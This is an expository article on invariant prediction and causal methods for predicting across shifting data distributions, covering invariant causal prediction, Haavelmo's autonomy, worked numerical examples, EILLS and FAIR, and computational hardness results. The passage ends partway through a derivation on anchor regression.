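# Invariant prediction and causal approaches to performance across several distributions

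## What does it mean to predict well across several distributions?

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning for models that are fitted to data from some settings and have to make predictions in others. The settings may be hospitals, countries, periods or experiments, and their data usually follow different probability distributions. These methods look for relations between variables that hold in every setting that supplied data, and predict from those relations. Much of the theory comes from the study of cause and effect, because the relation between an outcome and its causes often stays the same when other correlations change.

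Textbook machine learning assumes that training data and future data come from one distribution. Intensive care medicine shows what can happen when they don't. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when patients will deteriorate. Only 84 of the studies tested a model at a hospital outside the development data. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. At the new hospitals, AUROC was lower by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The direction is clear enough, but the average is a rough figure. Some of the change probably reflects who the patients were, since some groups are easier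 to rank than others, and two American datasets appear in 83% of the tested studies.

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, looked at what goes wrong inside the models. They trained six types of model separately on patients from a university hospital in Dresden and on MIMIC-IV, an American intensive care database, then tested each model on the other dataset. Models predicting mortality lost between 6 and 11.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Models predicting length of stay lost 15 to 20 points when moved from the American data to Dresden, but only 1 to 9 in the opposite direction.

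The individual features explain part of this. Heart rate relates to mortality in the same way in both places, with the lowest risk at around 70 to 80 beats per minute. But a low share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes goes with higher mortality in the American data and lower mortality in Dresden, probably because the two hospitals record patients without a ventilator differently. Oxygen share is an unstable feature, meaning one whose relation to the outcome changes between settings. Many papers call such features "spurious", which is a little misleading because the correlation is real within each hospital.

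### Observed environments and future ones

An environment is a setting whose data follow one distribution. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the observed environments, which supply the training data, from a larger set that contains them and also those where someone may later use the predictor. With data from ten countries, the larger set could be all the countries in the world. With economic records up to today, it could include every future economic scenario. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, call the collection of distributions that the variables may follow the "data universe" and stress that it need not come from any causal system.

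The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there. For a numerical outcome Y and a predictor f that uses the variables X, the loss is usually the squared error, so the risk in environment e is

R(f, e) = E[(Y − f(X))²],

where the expectation runs over the distribution of environment e. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default in machine learning, pools the training data from all observed environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. For linear predictors and squared error, that is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. The worst-case risk is the largest value of R(f, e) over the larger set of environments, and a predictor scores well on it only if its risk is low in every one of them.

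Nobody can compute that maximum from data, because most of the environments have not been observed. We therefore have to assume something about how they may differ from the observed ones. Weichwald and Peters (2020) make this point in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* for brain research, where each subject can count as an environment. If subjects differed arbitrarily, experiments on some of them could teach us nothing about the rest. The assumption is expressed as a perturbation class, the set of possible test distributions over which a method guarantees its worst-case risk. If the class is too small, it may omit distributions the user will encounter, but if it is too large, the resulting predictor is so conservative that it ignores useful information.

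The observed environments can help in choosing if the analyst keeps them separate. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another, 90% do. This difference is the evidence that the association between cows and green backgrounds is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures hides the difference and leaves only the overall association, so a classifier trained on the mixture may fail on a cow at the beach.

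### Causes, effects and interventions

A structural causal model is one way to state which parts of a system may change and which stay put. It has one equation for each variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes (also called its parents) and a noise term. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) offers an everyday case. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer makes people lose weight. Age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status complicate the link between smoking and cancer. Leaving out socio-economic status to keep things short, one could write:

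- smoking ← a function of age, occupation and noise
- lung cancer ← a function of smoking, age, occupation and noise
- weight loss ← a function of lung cancer and noise

As *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains, the arrows replace the equals sign to emphasise that each line describes how a variable comes about. One could solve the third line algebraically for lung cancer, but weight loss would still not cause the cancer.

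An intervention changes the equation or the noise of one or more variables and leaves the other equations unchanged. It may force a variable to a fixed value or only alter how the variable responds to its causes. Suppose a hospital introduces a screening programme. Doctors now find some cancers before the patients have lost weight, so the third equation changes while the second stays the same. A diet campaign would also change the third equation. People would lose weight, but their cancer risk would not change. A doctor who sees unexplained weight loss is still right to suspect cancer, so a variable can predict an outcome well even if changing the variable doesn't affect the outcome. Weichwald and Peters draw this distinction between observing a variable and setting it.

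A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the predictors and the outcome. In the example, occupation is a hidden confounder if the records omit it. Suppose most smokers work in mines in one region and in offices in another. In the mining region, smokers have more lung cancer than nonsmokers, partly because of the dust. A model fitted there with smoking as its only predictor will include the effect of the dust in its estimate of the effect of smoking. Its predictions for smokers in the office region will then be too high, even though the equation for lung cancer is the same in both places.

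### Why the equation for the outcome survives

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo worked out the reasoning behind this in the 1940s under the name "autonomy", a term taken from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) illustrates it with imagined speed tests of a car on a flat, dry road. The tests would give a relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the top speed that was accurate enough to drive by. But the relation would fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, so it has "very little autonomy". The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism and still holds when other parts change.

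The formal argument considers a system of several equations. Solving the system expresses each outcome as a function of the variables given from outside, and the solved equations describe the existing data as well as the original ones do. If one original equation changes, the others still hold by definition, but the solved equations generally all change, because each of them combines several of the originals. Haavelmo calls a relation that combines two or more others "confluent", and notes that it can never be more autonomous than the relations that went into it.

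His banking example shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. He assumes that high interest rates slow price rises, and that banks, to protect their liquidity, raise their rates whenever credit expands. Credit expansion also pushes prices up, so in the data prices rise when interest rates rise, and an observer might conclude that higher rates cause inflation. If the banks set rates in some other way, that correlation disappears, but the equations for savers, firms and prices continue to hold.

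Suppose the outcome is generated as Y ← f(direct causes, noise), where the noise is independent of the direct causes, and both f and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. Once the direct causes are fixed, only the noise is random, so the conditional distribution of Y given its direct causes is also the same in every environment. This proves a result that Bühlmann states for general equations and that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state for linear ones. A set of predictors is called invariant if the outcome has the same conditional distribution given those predictors in every environment considered. Under the assumptions above, the direct causes always form an invariant set, but there may be others.

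These conditions are easy to violate. No environment may act on the equation for Y, and a slight change in what Y measures can break this rule. If Y is a diagnosis of lung cancer in the hospital records rather than the disease itself, the screening programme acts on Y, because it detects cancers that would otherwise go unrecorded. The set of direct causes must also be complete. Peters and colleagues point out that invariance can fail when the analyst omits a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one.

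Autonomy is itself an assumption. In genetics, a researcher who knocks out a gene wants to replace the equation for that gene and keep all the others, but *Causal Structure Learning* warns that knockouts with strong off-target effects disturb other equations too. *Causal Inference* (2025) also treats autonomy as the link between observed data and the results of interventions, and notes that real systems do not always satisfy it. Haavelmo observed that two equations can look identical on paper and differ in autonomy, so finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge as well as intuition. He wrote that "it is an art." He also distinguished autonomy from persistence, because a relation may have held in all the data so far simply because nothing has yet happened that would upset it. Stability across the observed environments therefore does not prove that a predictive relation will be stable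 across the larger set.

The relation between an outcome and one of its effects is confluent in Haavelmo's sense. The probability of cancer given weight loss depends on the equations for both cancer and weight loss, so a change in either can shift it. But if the new hospital has the same screening policy and similar patients, weight loss will be as informative there as it was before, and a model that ignores it will predict worse than one that uses it. Weichwald and Peters describe the same trade-off for a brain signal downstream of the outcome: including the signal improves predictions for subjects who resemble the training subject, but may ruin them for subjects in whom something between the outcome and the signal has changed.

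### A two-variable example

A small model with one cause and one effect puts numbers on the trade-off:

- Y ← X1 + N, where the noise N has variance 1
- X2 ← Y + M, where the noise M has variance t

X1 has variance v, all the variables have mean zero, and X1, N and M are independent. For example, X1 could be exposure to smoke, Y the severity of a disease and X2 a symptom. Environments differ only in v and t, so the equation for Y is the same everywhere and X1 alone is an invariant set. The two training environments are A, with v = 1 and t = 0.25, and B, with v = 2 and t = 1. In the test environment t = 100, which makes the symptom almost pure noise.

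Arjovsky and colleagues use the same chain from X1 to Y to X2. In their version the noise in Y also varies between environments, whereas here it stays fixed.

Take any linear predictor aX1 + bX2. Substituting the two equations gives the error

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N − bM.

The three terms are independent, so their variances add up, and the risk is (1 − a − b)²v + (1 − b)² + b²t. Whatever v and t may be, the choice a = 1 − b removes the first term and does no harm to the others. It is therefore enough to consider predictors of the form (1 − b)X1 + bX2, whose risk is

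**(1 − b)² + b²t.**

The weight b on the symptom X2 lets the predictor recover part of the noise N, which X2 inherits from Y but X1 cannot reveal. This shrinks the term (1 − b)². The weight also lets in the symptom's measurement noise, which adds the term b²t. Within a single environment the best compromise is b = 1/(1 + t), which is 0.8 in A, 0.5 in B and about 0.01 in the test environment. The formula does not contain the variance v, so if environments differed only in how much smoke people inhale, the best weights on X1 and X2 would be the same everywhere and using the symptom would be safe.

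ERM with equal weight on A and B minimises the average of the two risks. The average of 0.25 and 1 is 0.625, so ERM minimises (1 − b)² + 0.625b², which gives b = 1/1.625, or 0.615. The table compares this predictor with X1 alone and with the best predictors for A and for B.

| Predictor | b | Risk in A (t = 0.25) | Risk in B (t = 1) | Risk in the test environment (t = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
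| X1 alone | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best for B | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 25.25 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.615 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 38.02 |
| Best for A | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 64.04 |

Pooled ERM has about a quarter of the risk of X1 alone in training environment A and about half in B, and fresh test cases from A and B would show the same advantage. In the test environment, its risk is 38 times that of X1 alone. A larger sample would not help, because 0.615 is the exact minimiser of the average risk over A and B and contains no estimation error. The problem is that a predictor that minimises this average can still have high risk in a new environment.

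Whether to drop the symptom depends on how large its noise variance t can become, which neither training environment determines. Setting (1 − b)² + b²t equal to 1 and solving for t gives 2/b − 1, which is 2.25 for b = 0.615. Pooled ERM has lower risk than X1 alone as long as t stays below 2.25, which is more than twice its level in B. If t can grow without limit, every predictor with nonzero b has an unbounded worst-case risk, so the only safe predictor is X1 alone.

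Fitting A and B separately, though, gives a clue about which variable to trust. Least squares on both variables gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in A, but 0.5 and 0.5 in B. Least squares on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 in both, with the same leftover variance. Some methods use such comparisons to search for what is stable across environments. Invariant causal prediction tests sets of predictors for invariance, while anchor regression and invariant risk minimisation build a preference for stability into the fitting.

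The other response is to protect the worst known group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) takes a fixed list of groups, here A and B, and minimises the largest of their risks, without trying to identify which relations are stable. Its guarantee covers the listed groups and mixtures of them. A search for stable relations aims to predict well in unobserved environments too, but it succeeds only if the differences between A and B reveal which relations will change later.

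## How does invariant causal prediction find the causes of an outcome?

Haavelmo reasoned that if nothing interferes with the equation for the outcome, the direct causes form an invariant set. Peters and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, from invariance to causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), uses data from several environments to check which sets of predictors are invariant. It eliminates any set that fails the check, because that set cannot be the complete set of direct causes. The analyst doesn't need a causal diagram or knowledge of which variables the environments act on. Bühlmann suspects that nobody tried this earlier because invariance is hard to detect without large datasets.

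In its linear version, the method assumes that there is a set of predictors S\* and a list of coefficients β, nonzero only for the members of S\*, such that in every environment

Y = μ + Xβ + ε,

where μ is a constant and the noise ε is independent of the predictors in S\* and has the same distribution everywhere. The predictors themselves may have any distribution in any environment. Without hidden confounders or interference with Y, the direct causes satisfy this assumption, but other sets may satisfy it as well, and most of the method's difficulties come from that.

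### Testing every set of predictors

The algorithm takes a significance level α, typically 0.05, and has three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the subset is invariant across the observed environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that all the kept subsets have in common.

The third step is necessary because the data cannot show which surviving set is the right one. A variable that belongs to every surviving set must belong to the right one.

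Any valid test of invariance will do in the first step, and Peters and colleagues propose two. One adapts a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. Set aside environment e, fit least squares on all the other environments, and use the fit to predict the outcomes in e. Call the vector of prediction errors D, the number of observations in e n, and the number in the other environments m. If the coefficients and the noise variance are the same everywhere, and the noise is Gaussian, then

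D′Σ⁻¹D / (σ̂²n) follows an F distribution with n and m − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom,

where |S| is the number of predictors in the set and σ̂² is the noise variance estimated from the other environments. The matrix Σ allows for the fresh noise in e and for the estimation error in the fitted coefficients. In large samples the statistic is roughly the mean squared error in e divided by the mean squared error elsewhere, so it should be close to 1 for an invariant set. The analyst repeats this for each environment and rejects the set if any of the p-values falls below α divided by the number of environments.

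The other, quicker test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments, with a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. It is approximate because it ignores the estimation error in the coefficients, but it extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression. Neither test checks everything that invariance requires, since two distributions can share a mean and a variance and still differ. Both tests therefore have less power to reject sets that are not invariant, but this does not make them more likely to reject an invariant set, which also has equal coefficients and equal residual variances across environments.

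The two-variable example has four subsets. With unlimited data from A and B, the regressions come out as follows.

| Predictors | Weights in A | Weights in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.00 | 3.00 | Rejected |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Kept |
| X2 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.75 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Rejected |

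ICP rejects every set except {X1}, so it returns X1, the true cause. The Chow-type test easily rejects {X2} because the line fitted in A has a mean squared error of 0.22 in A and 0.83 in B, a ratio of about 3.7 instead of 1.

To identify X1 as a cause here, ICP needs the variance of X1 to differ between A and B, because that difference changes the distribution of Y. It does not need the symptom's noise variance t to differ. If the variance of X1 had been 1 in both, the variance of Y would have been 2 in both, and the empty set would have passed alongside {X1}. These two sets share no variables, so ICP would have returned nothing, even though X1 would still have been a cause of Y. If X1's variance had changed but t had not, {X1} and {X1, X2} would both have passed, and ICP would still have returned their intersection, {X1}.

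With a finite sample, ICP can also fail to reject a set that it should reject. The empty set is the hardest of the three bad sets to reject here, because the test must distinguish a variance of 2 from a variance of 3. An ordinary F-test at the 5% level needs roughly 200 Gaussian observations from each environment to have an 80% chance of doing so, and if it fails, ICP returns no variables.

### Why false causes rarely get in

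The main theorem says that the output lies within S\* with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is short. If the test does not reject S\*, then S\* is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that is missing from one of its members. A valid test rejects the invariant set S\* with probability at most α. So

P(output ⊆ S\*) ≥ P(S\* not rejected) ≥ 1 − α.

The method can run thousands of tests at the 5% level without correcting for their number, because only an error in the test of S\* itself can break the guarantee. Wrongly keeping another set can only shrink the output, and rejecting other sets still leaves the output within S\* as long as S\* is kept.

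The same approach gives confidence intervals for the coefficients. The method computes an ordinary interval from the pooled data for each set the test does not reject, then takes the union of these intervals. The union contains the true coefficient unless the test rejects S\* or the interval for S\* misses the coefficient. Each of these errors has probability at most α, so the coverage is at least 1 − 2α.

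An empty output satisfies ICP's guarantee trivially. With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the invariance hypothesis because there is no other environment to compare, so ICP identifies no causes except when a test errs, which is rare. With unlimited data, adding an environment can enlarge the set of causes that ICP identifies but cannot shrink it. Merging environments also preserves the guarantee, but it may hide the differences between them that ICP needs to identify causes.

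The analyst can also create environments without an experiment, by splitting one dataset on any variable that Y does not affect, such as one settled before Y. Splitting on the symptom X2 would be a mistake, because patients with high values of X2 tend to have high values of the noise in Y, which would make the equation for Y look different in the two halves.

### When the method finds every cause

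For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that any one of three designs identifies all the direct causes, given unlimited data:

- For each predictor there is an environment that forces that predictor alone to a fixed value, different from its usual mean.
- For each predictor there is an environment that changes the variance or the mean of that predictor's noise alone.
- A single extra environment rescales or shifts the noise of all the predictors at once, by random amounts drawn from continuous distributions.

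The proofs all work by contradiction. Suppose a set passes the test but leaves out a true cause. Its residual then still contains some of the predictors with nonzero weights, and at least one of these has no directed path to any of the others. In the environment that disturbs this predictor, the disturbance reaches the residual only through it, so nothing can cancel the disturbance and the residual's distribution changes. This contradicts the assumption that the set passed.

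These designs are demanding because they disturb every predictor. A further theorem shows that a single intervention can be enough to identify all the direct causes of Y, even if the analyst does not know which variable it acted on. The intervention must act on a direct cause that every other direct cause influences, and the coefficients must not take special values that make effects cancel exactly. Intervening on an effect of Y is much less useful because it only helps to rule that variable out.

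The condition about the usual mean looks like a technicality, but Peters and colleagues give an example where it matters. Call the predictors U and W, to keep them apart from X1 and X2:

- U ← noise
- W ← −U + noise
- Y ← U + W + noise

The noise terms of U and W have mean zero and the same distribution. Without any intervention, U cancels out of the sum U + W, so Y is the noise of W plus its own noise. This is still true when U is forced to zero. When W is forced to zero, Y becomes the noise of U plus its own, which has the same distribution. The distribution of Y is therefore identical in all three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no causes, even though both causes were intervened on. Forcing W to 5 instead would have shifted the mean of Y, and the empty set would have failed the test.

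According to Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, if the environments are varied enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and no variable downstream of Y. The set of direct causes is therefore the smallest invariant set, but it is seldom the only one, because adding an irrelevant variable to it doesn't spoil invariance. The environments are varied enough if every set that contains a variable downstream of Y fails in some pair of environments, and every set that omits a direct cause does too. In the two-variable example, the change in t meets the first condition and the change in the variance of X1 meets the second.

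The condition on the causes can fail even when the environments differ greatly. In Patel's example, the outcome levels off after a large shift in one cause. Changes in the other causes then no longer show in the outcome, so sets of predictors that omit them start to pass the invariance test.

### Simulations, yeast genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. The models were linear and Gaussian, with 5 to 40 variables and a few hundred observations from each of two environments. At the 95% confidence level, ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, even though the simulations sometimes intervened on the outcome itself, which violates an assumption of the theory. The error rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more.

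ICP was less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It was the best method in 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers causal directions from non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54, even though it has no theoretical justification for data of this kind. ICP's advantage is that when it identifies any causes, they are usually correct.

The test on yeast used real interventions, which were deletions of single genes. The data cover the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Ordinary yeast formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. The activity of one target gene, YMR321C, varies more among the deletion strains, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test for that gene. After conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, Peters and colleagues could no longer find a difference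 between the two environments.

Each predicted cause was tested on the strain that lacked that gene, which had been left out when making the prediction. A prediction counted as correct if the target gene's activity in that strain fell in the highest or lowest 1% of its usual range. By that criterion, ICP got six of its eight predictions right. A random guess is right 9.2% of the time, so guessing would get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand tries. Each competing method got one or two of its eight strongest predictions right.

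This is good evidence that the predictions are better than chance, but eight is a small number, and the hit rate depends on the settings. Accepting models that fit less well produced 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. The criterion also counts indirect effects, so meeting it does not show that a cause is *direct*. ICP reported only eight of about nine million possible gene pairs, although several hundred thousand would meet the criterion (some by chance) if 9.2% of all pairs do.

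Its application to education has no such check. The data describe 4,739 American pupils, and the outcome is whether they earned a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles, assuming that distance has no direct influence on the outcome. The 13 attributes form 8,192 subsets, and the test kept 1,565 of them. Two coefficients had 90% intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both findings are plausible, but a hidden confounder such as the quality of the neighbourhood could explain either. The distance to college also clearly created only a mild contrast between the two groups, since the test kept about a fifth of all subsets.

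### What can go wrong

The number of subsets to test doubles with each added predictor, so 13 predictors give 8,192 subsets and 40 give about a trillion. ICP can often stop early, but only when its output is empty. It can end the search as soon as the sets that the test has not rejected have no predictor in common. If it starts with the empty set and the test does not reject it, the search ends there.

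For the others, the analyst can limit the size of the sets or first narrow the predictors with a variable selection method such as the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues picked ten candidate genes per target and tested sets of up to three. If the preselection keeps all the true causes with probability 1 − α, the guarantee drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

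An intervention on Y breaks the invariance assumption. Usually no set is then invariant, and with enough data the test rejects all of them. This failure is fairly harmless, because the analyst can see from the rejections that something is wrong with the model. If the intervention affects only a few environments, the analyst can set an upper limit on how many are affected, test each set on every collection of environments that leaves out at most that many, and keep the set if it passes on any of them. This adds more tests to an already long search.

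Hidden confounders are a more serious problem, because they can make ICP return an indirect cause instead of a direct one. For example, environments might differ in the price of cigarettes, which affects lung cancer only through smoking, while an unrecorded occupation, mining, raises both smoking and cancer. Where cigarettes are expensive, the people who still smoke are more often miners, so smokers there have more cancer and the set {smoking} fails the test. The sets {price} and {price, smoking} pass, so ICP returns price, an indirect cause of lung cancer. Peters and colleagues prove that, as long as no dependencies cancel exactly, the population version of ICP returns only direct or indirect causes of Y, even with hidden confounders.

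Invariant causal prediction also has a version for data with hidden confounders, which only requires Y − Xβ to have the same distribution in every environment. This version is harder to compute because regression no longer yields the right β. The analyst has to try a grid of values instead, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

Another weakness is that the intersection need not be invariant itself, so ICP's cautious list of causes may not be a good set of predictors. Suppose the records in the two-variable example list smoke exposure twice, in cigarettes and in packs. Each version passes the test on its own. The two sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns the empty set, which failed the test. Using the empty set for prediction means predicting a constant, whose risk is 2 in A and 3 in B. Exact duplicates are easy to spot and remove, but very similar predictors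 cause the same problem in samples of ordinary size.

### Nonlinear relations

The guarantee does not need linearity. In general models, a set of predictors is invariant if the environment label adds no information about Y once those predictors are known, and this is the hypothesis to test. If the noise is additive, one can fit a flexible regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals across environments, as in the quick linear test. Bühlmann lists the R package nonlinearICP for such models.

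The hard part is finding a test that keeps to its target error rate. Environments that differ strongly help identify the causes, but their data also lie in different regions, which can lead a test to reject the true causes even when Y depends on them in the same way in every environment. Patel measured how often several test designs rejected the true causes in simulated data, with a target of 5%. One design, which grouped observations by their predicted outcome, rejected them in 49% of the runs with linear models. Another, the generalised covariance measure, rejected them in all of those runs. Patel's preferred design groups observations by the predictors themselves and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its error rates were between 6% and 9%.

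The proof of the guarantee relies on the test of S\*. In Patel's experiments with 1,000 candidate predictors and four true causes, the nonlinear version of ICP returned on average 0.38 false causes per run at a sample size of 1,000.

Low power was the bigger problem. Patel scored each output by its overlap with the true causes, meaning the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in either. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted about 25 of the 210 four-variable subsets it examined, and their intersection was empty. Even at 2,000, the average overlap was only 0.41, with no false causes. Ordinary linear ICP reached 0.50 on the same nonlinear data, also with no false causes, while the lasso found all four causes along with six false ones. Each figure is an average of just eight simulated models, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign here that the flexible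 test was worth using.

Patel also tried returning the smallest surviving set instead of the intersection. This rule found more of the causes, with an overlap of 0.50 at the largest sample size, but it returned 0.62 false causes per run. It stops at the smallest size where any set passes, so one wrongly accepted variable can decide the result.

### Keeping the effects that stay stable

ICP is designed to find causes, so it can leave out variables that would improve prediction. If the symptom's noise variance t were the same in both training environments, X1 and X2 together would be invariant and would predict better than X1, but ICP would still return X1 alone. Anyone who mainly wants to predict might therefore choose the most predictive invariant set instead of the intersection of all invariant sets.

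*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) develops this idea with the stable blanket. The Markov blanket of Y consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict Y. The stable blanket excludes the direct effects of Y that the environments intervene on, along with everything downstream of them. It is the smallest set of the remaining variables that carries all their information about Y. In the example, the stable blanket is {X1, X2} when t is fixed and {X1} when t changes.

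Stabilized regression ranks variables twice, once for membership in the stable blanket and once for overall predictive value. Comparing the rankings shows which variables predict well but not stably. These variables may also interest a biologist, because they point to the parts of the system that the experiments disturbed.

The stable blanket depends on the training environments, so it can include an effect of Y that was stable in all of them but later turns into noise, as the symptom does in the test environment. Predicting from the causes alone remains safe as long as the equation for Y does not change.

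### Penalties in place of tests

Another line of work drops the tests and puts invariance into the objective that the regression minimises. In their method, EILLS, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, start from the sum of the risks over the environments and add a penalty. For each predictor with a nonzero coefficient, and for each environment, the penalty is the squared covariance between that predictor and the residual:

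Σₑ E[(Y − Xβ)²] + γ Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (E[(Y − Xβ)Xⱼ])².

Here e indexes the environments, j indexes the predictors, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with every predictor it uses. The penalty is therefore zero only if the same coefficients are the least-squares solution for the chosen predictors in every environment. The sum of risks keeps the method from choosing no predictors.

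In the two-variable example, pooled ERM has a summed risk of 0.77. Its residual has a covariance with X2 of 0.23 in A and −0.23 in B. These covariances cancel in the pooled data but not in the penalty, which is 0.107γ. Using X1 alone gives a summed risk of 2, and using no predictors gives 5, both with no penalty. Once γ exceeds about 13.5, X1 alone has a lower total of risk and penalty than any other linear predictor. Just below that value, a predictor that uses only X2 still has a lower total.

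EILLS has an advantage over ICP when X1's variance stays at 1 in both environments. ICP then returns nothing, because the empty set passes its test. EILLS doesn't penalize the empty set either, but it selects X1 because that gives a lower risk. In general, EILLS finds the right coefficients if every set that would bias the pooled regression has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. Fan and colleagues show that this condition is weaker than the one ICP needs to recover all the causes, and that two environments can be enough.

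EILLS has no counterpart to ICP's 1 − α guarantee. It nearly always selects something, and its selection can include stable effects of Y, so a selected variable need not be a cause. It also compares only coefficients, which can agree by coincidence. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, using the same chain from X1 to Y to X2. Y has a variance of 1, half of it from X1, and X2 equals sY plus noise of variance 1, with s = 0.5 in one environment and s = 2 in the other. Regressing Y on X2 gives the weight s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. X1 alone and X2 alone also have the same average risk, 0.5, so EILLS cannot distinguish between them. The tests in ICP would detect that the residual variance for X2 differs between the environments, at 0.8 and 0.2. Such coincidences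 require precisely matched numbers, though, and interventions of random strength produce them with probability zero.

FAIR extends the approach to nonlinear models. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, set it up as a contest between a predictor g and one opponent f for each environment, all of which can be neural networks. The opponent sees only the variables that g uses and tries to maximise

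E[(Y − g)f − f²/2].

The best f is the difference between the true conditional mean of Y in that environment and the prediction g, which makes the opponent's objective half the mean squared difference. The penalty is zero only if the predictor equals the conditional mean of Y, given the variables it uses, in every environment. Unlike ICP, this method allows the noise variance to differ between environments.

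Gu and colleagues prove that, with γ above a threshold and enough data, FAIR estimates the invariant relation about as accurately as if the right variables were known in advance. They call these variables "pragmatic direct causes" because the variables match the direct causes only if the interventions are rich enough. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the contest, but in practice they train the networks by gradient steps and replace the on-off choice of variables with a smooth approximation. This training is not guaranteed to reach the exact solution.

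### Is there a fast way to find invariant sets?

Like ICP, EILLS needs an exponential search to be sure of finding its minimum. The 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues proves that even a simplified problem is NP-hard. The task is to decide, given the exact covariances of all the variables in two environments, whether any set of predictors has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. A method that always solved this in a time bounded by a power of the number of predictors could be used to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check in a similarly bounded time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, so better programming alone is unlikely to remove the need for an exponential search.

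The proof translates 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into the problem of deciding whether an invariant set exists. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies all of them. For any such list, Gu and colleagues construct two sets of covariances so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to one invariant set. Any method that can decide whether an invariant set exists can therefore solve 3SAT. The covariances are exact, so more data would not help. The problem remains hard (in a slightly weaker sense) when the environments determine a single answer, and also when all the non-invariant sets are far from invariant.

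Finding the best small set of predictors is also hard in sparse regression, but the lasso runs fast and still predicts reasonably well. The theorem rules out a comparable method that works in general for invariance. It concerns the worst case, though, and real datasets may be much easier. With 20 predictors, a computer can test all of the roughly one million subsets.

The remaining options are to add assumptions or accept a weaker result. Gu and colleagues do some of both, with a modified lasso that penalises each predictor according to how much the fitted relations shift between environments when that predictor is included. To measure this shift, the method searches only small sets of predictors, and a setting k controls how far the search goes. With a small k, the method is fast and finds the invariant solution if the variables have a suitable simple structure. Raising k to the number of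 predictors removes the need for that structure but makes the computing time exponential again. Strengthening the penalty moves the solution smoothly from pooled least squares to the invariant predictor, so an analyst can also choose a solution in between.

Other recent proposals also replace subset tests with continuous objectives. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) does this while allowing hidden confounders. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) penalises a predictor if, within any environment, its mean squared error depends on the value it predicts. The penalty allows the mean squared error to differ between environments, so this method, like FAIR, tolerates noise whose variance changes between them.

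## When is the causal predictor the safest one, and when is it too cautious?

Even when the causes of an outcome are known, whether to predict from them alone depends on the perturbation class. In the two-variable example, pooled ERM predicts better than X1 alone in both training environments but far worse in the test environment. If the perturbation class contains arbitrarily large shifts in the predictors, nothing beats the causal coefficients, which are the coefficients in the structural equation for Y. If the shifts are bounded, a compromise between the causal coefficients and least squares does better, and anchor regression computes it.

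### Why unlimited shifts favour the causes

Suppose Y ← Xβ + ξ, where β holds the causal coefficients and ξ collects the noise and the influence of any hidden confounders. Environments may change X, but they leave this equation and the distribution of ξ alone. A predictor with coefficients b then makes the error

Y − Xb = X(β − b) + ξ.

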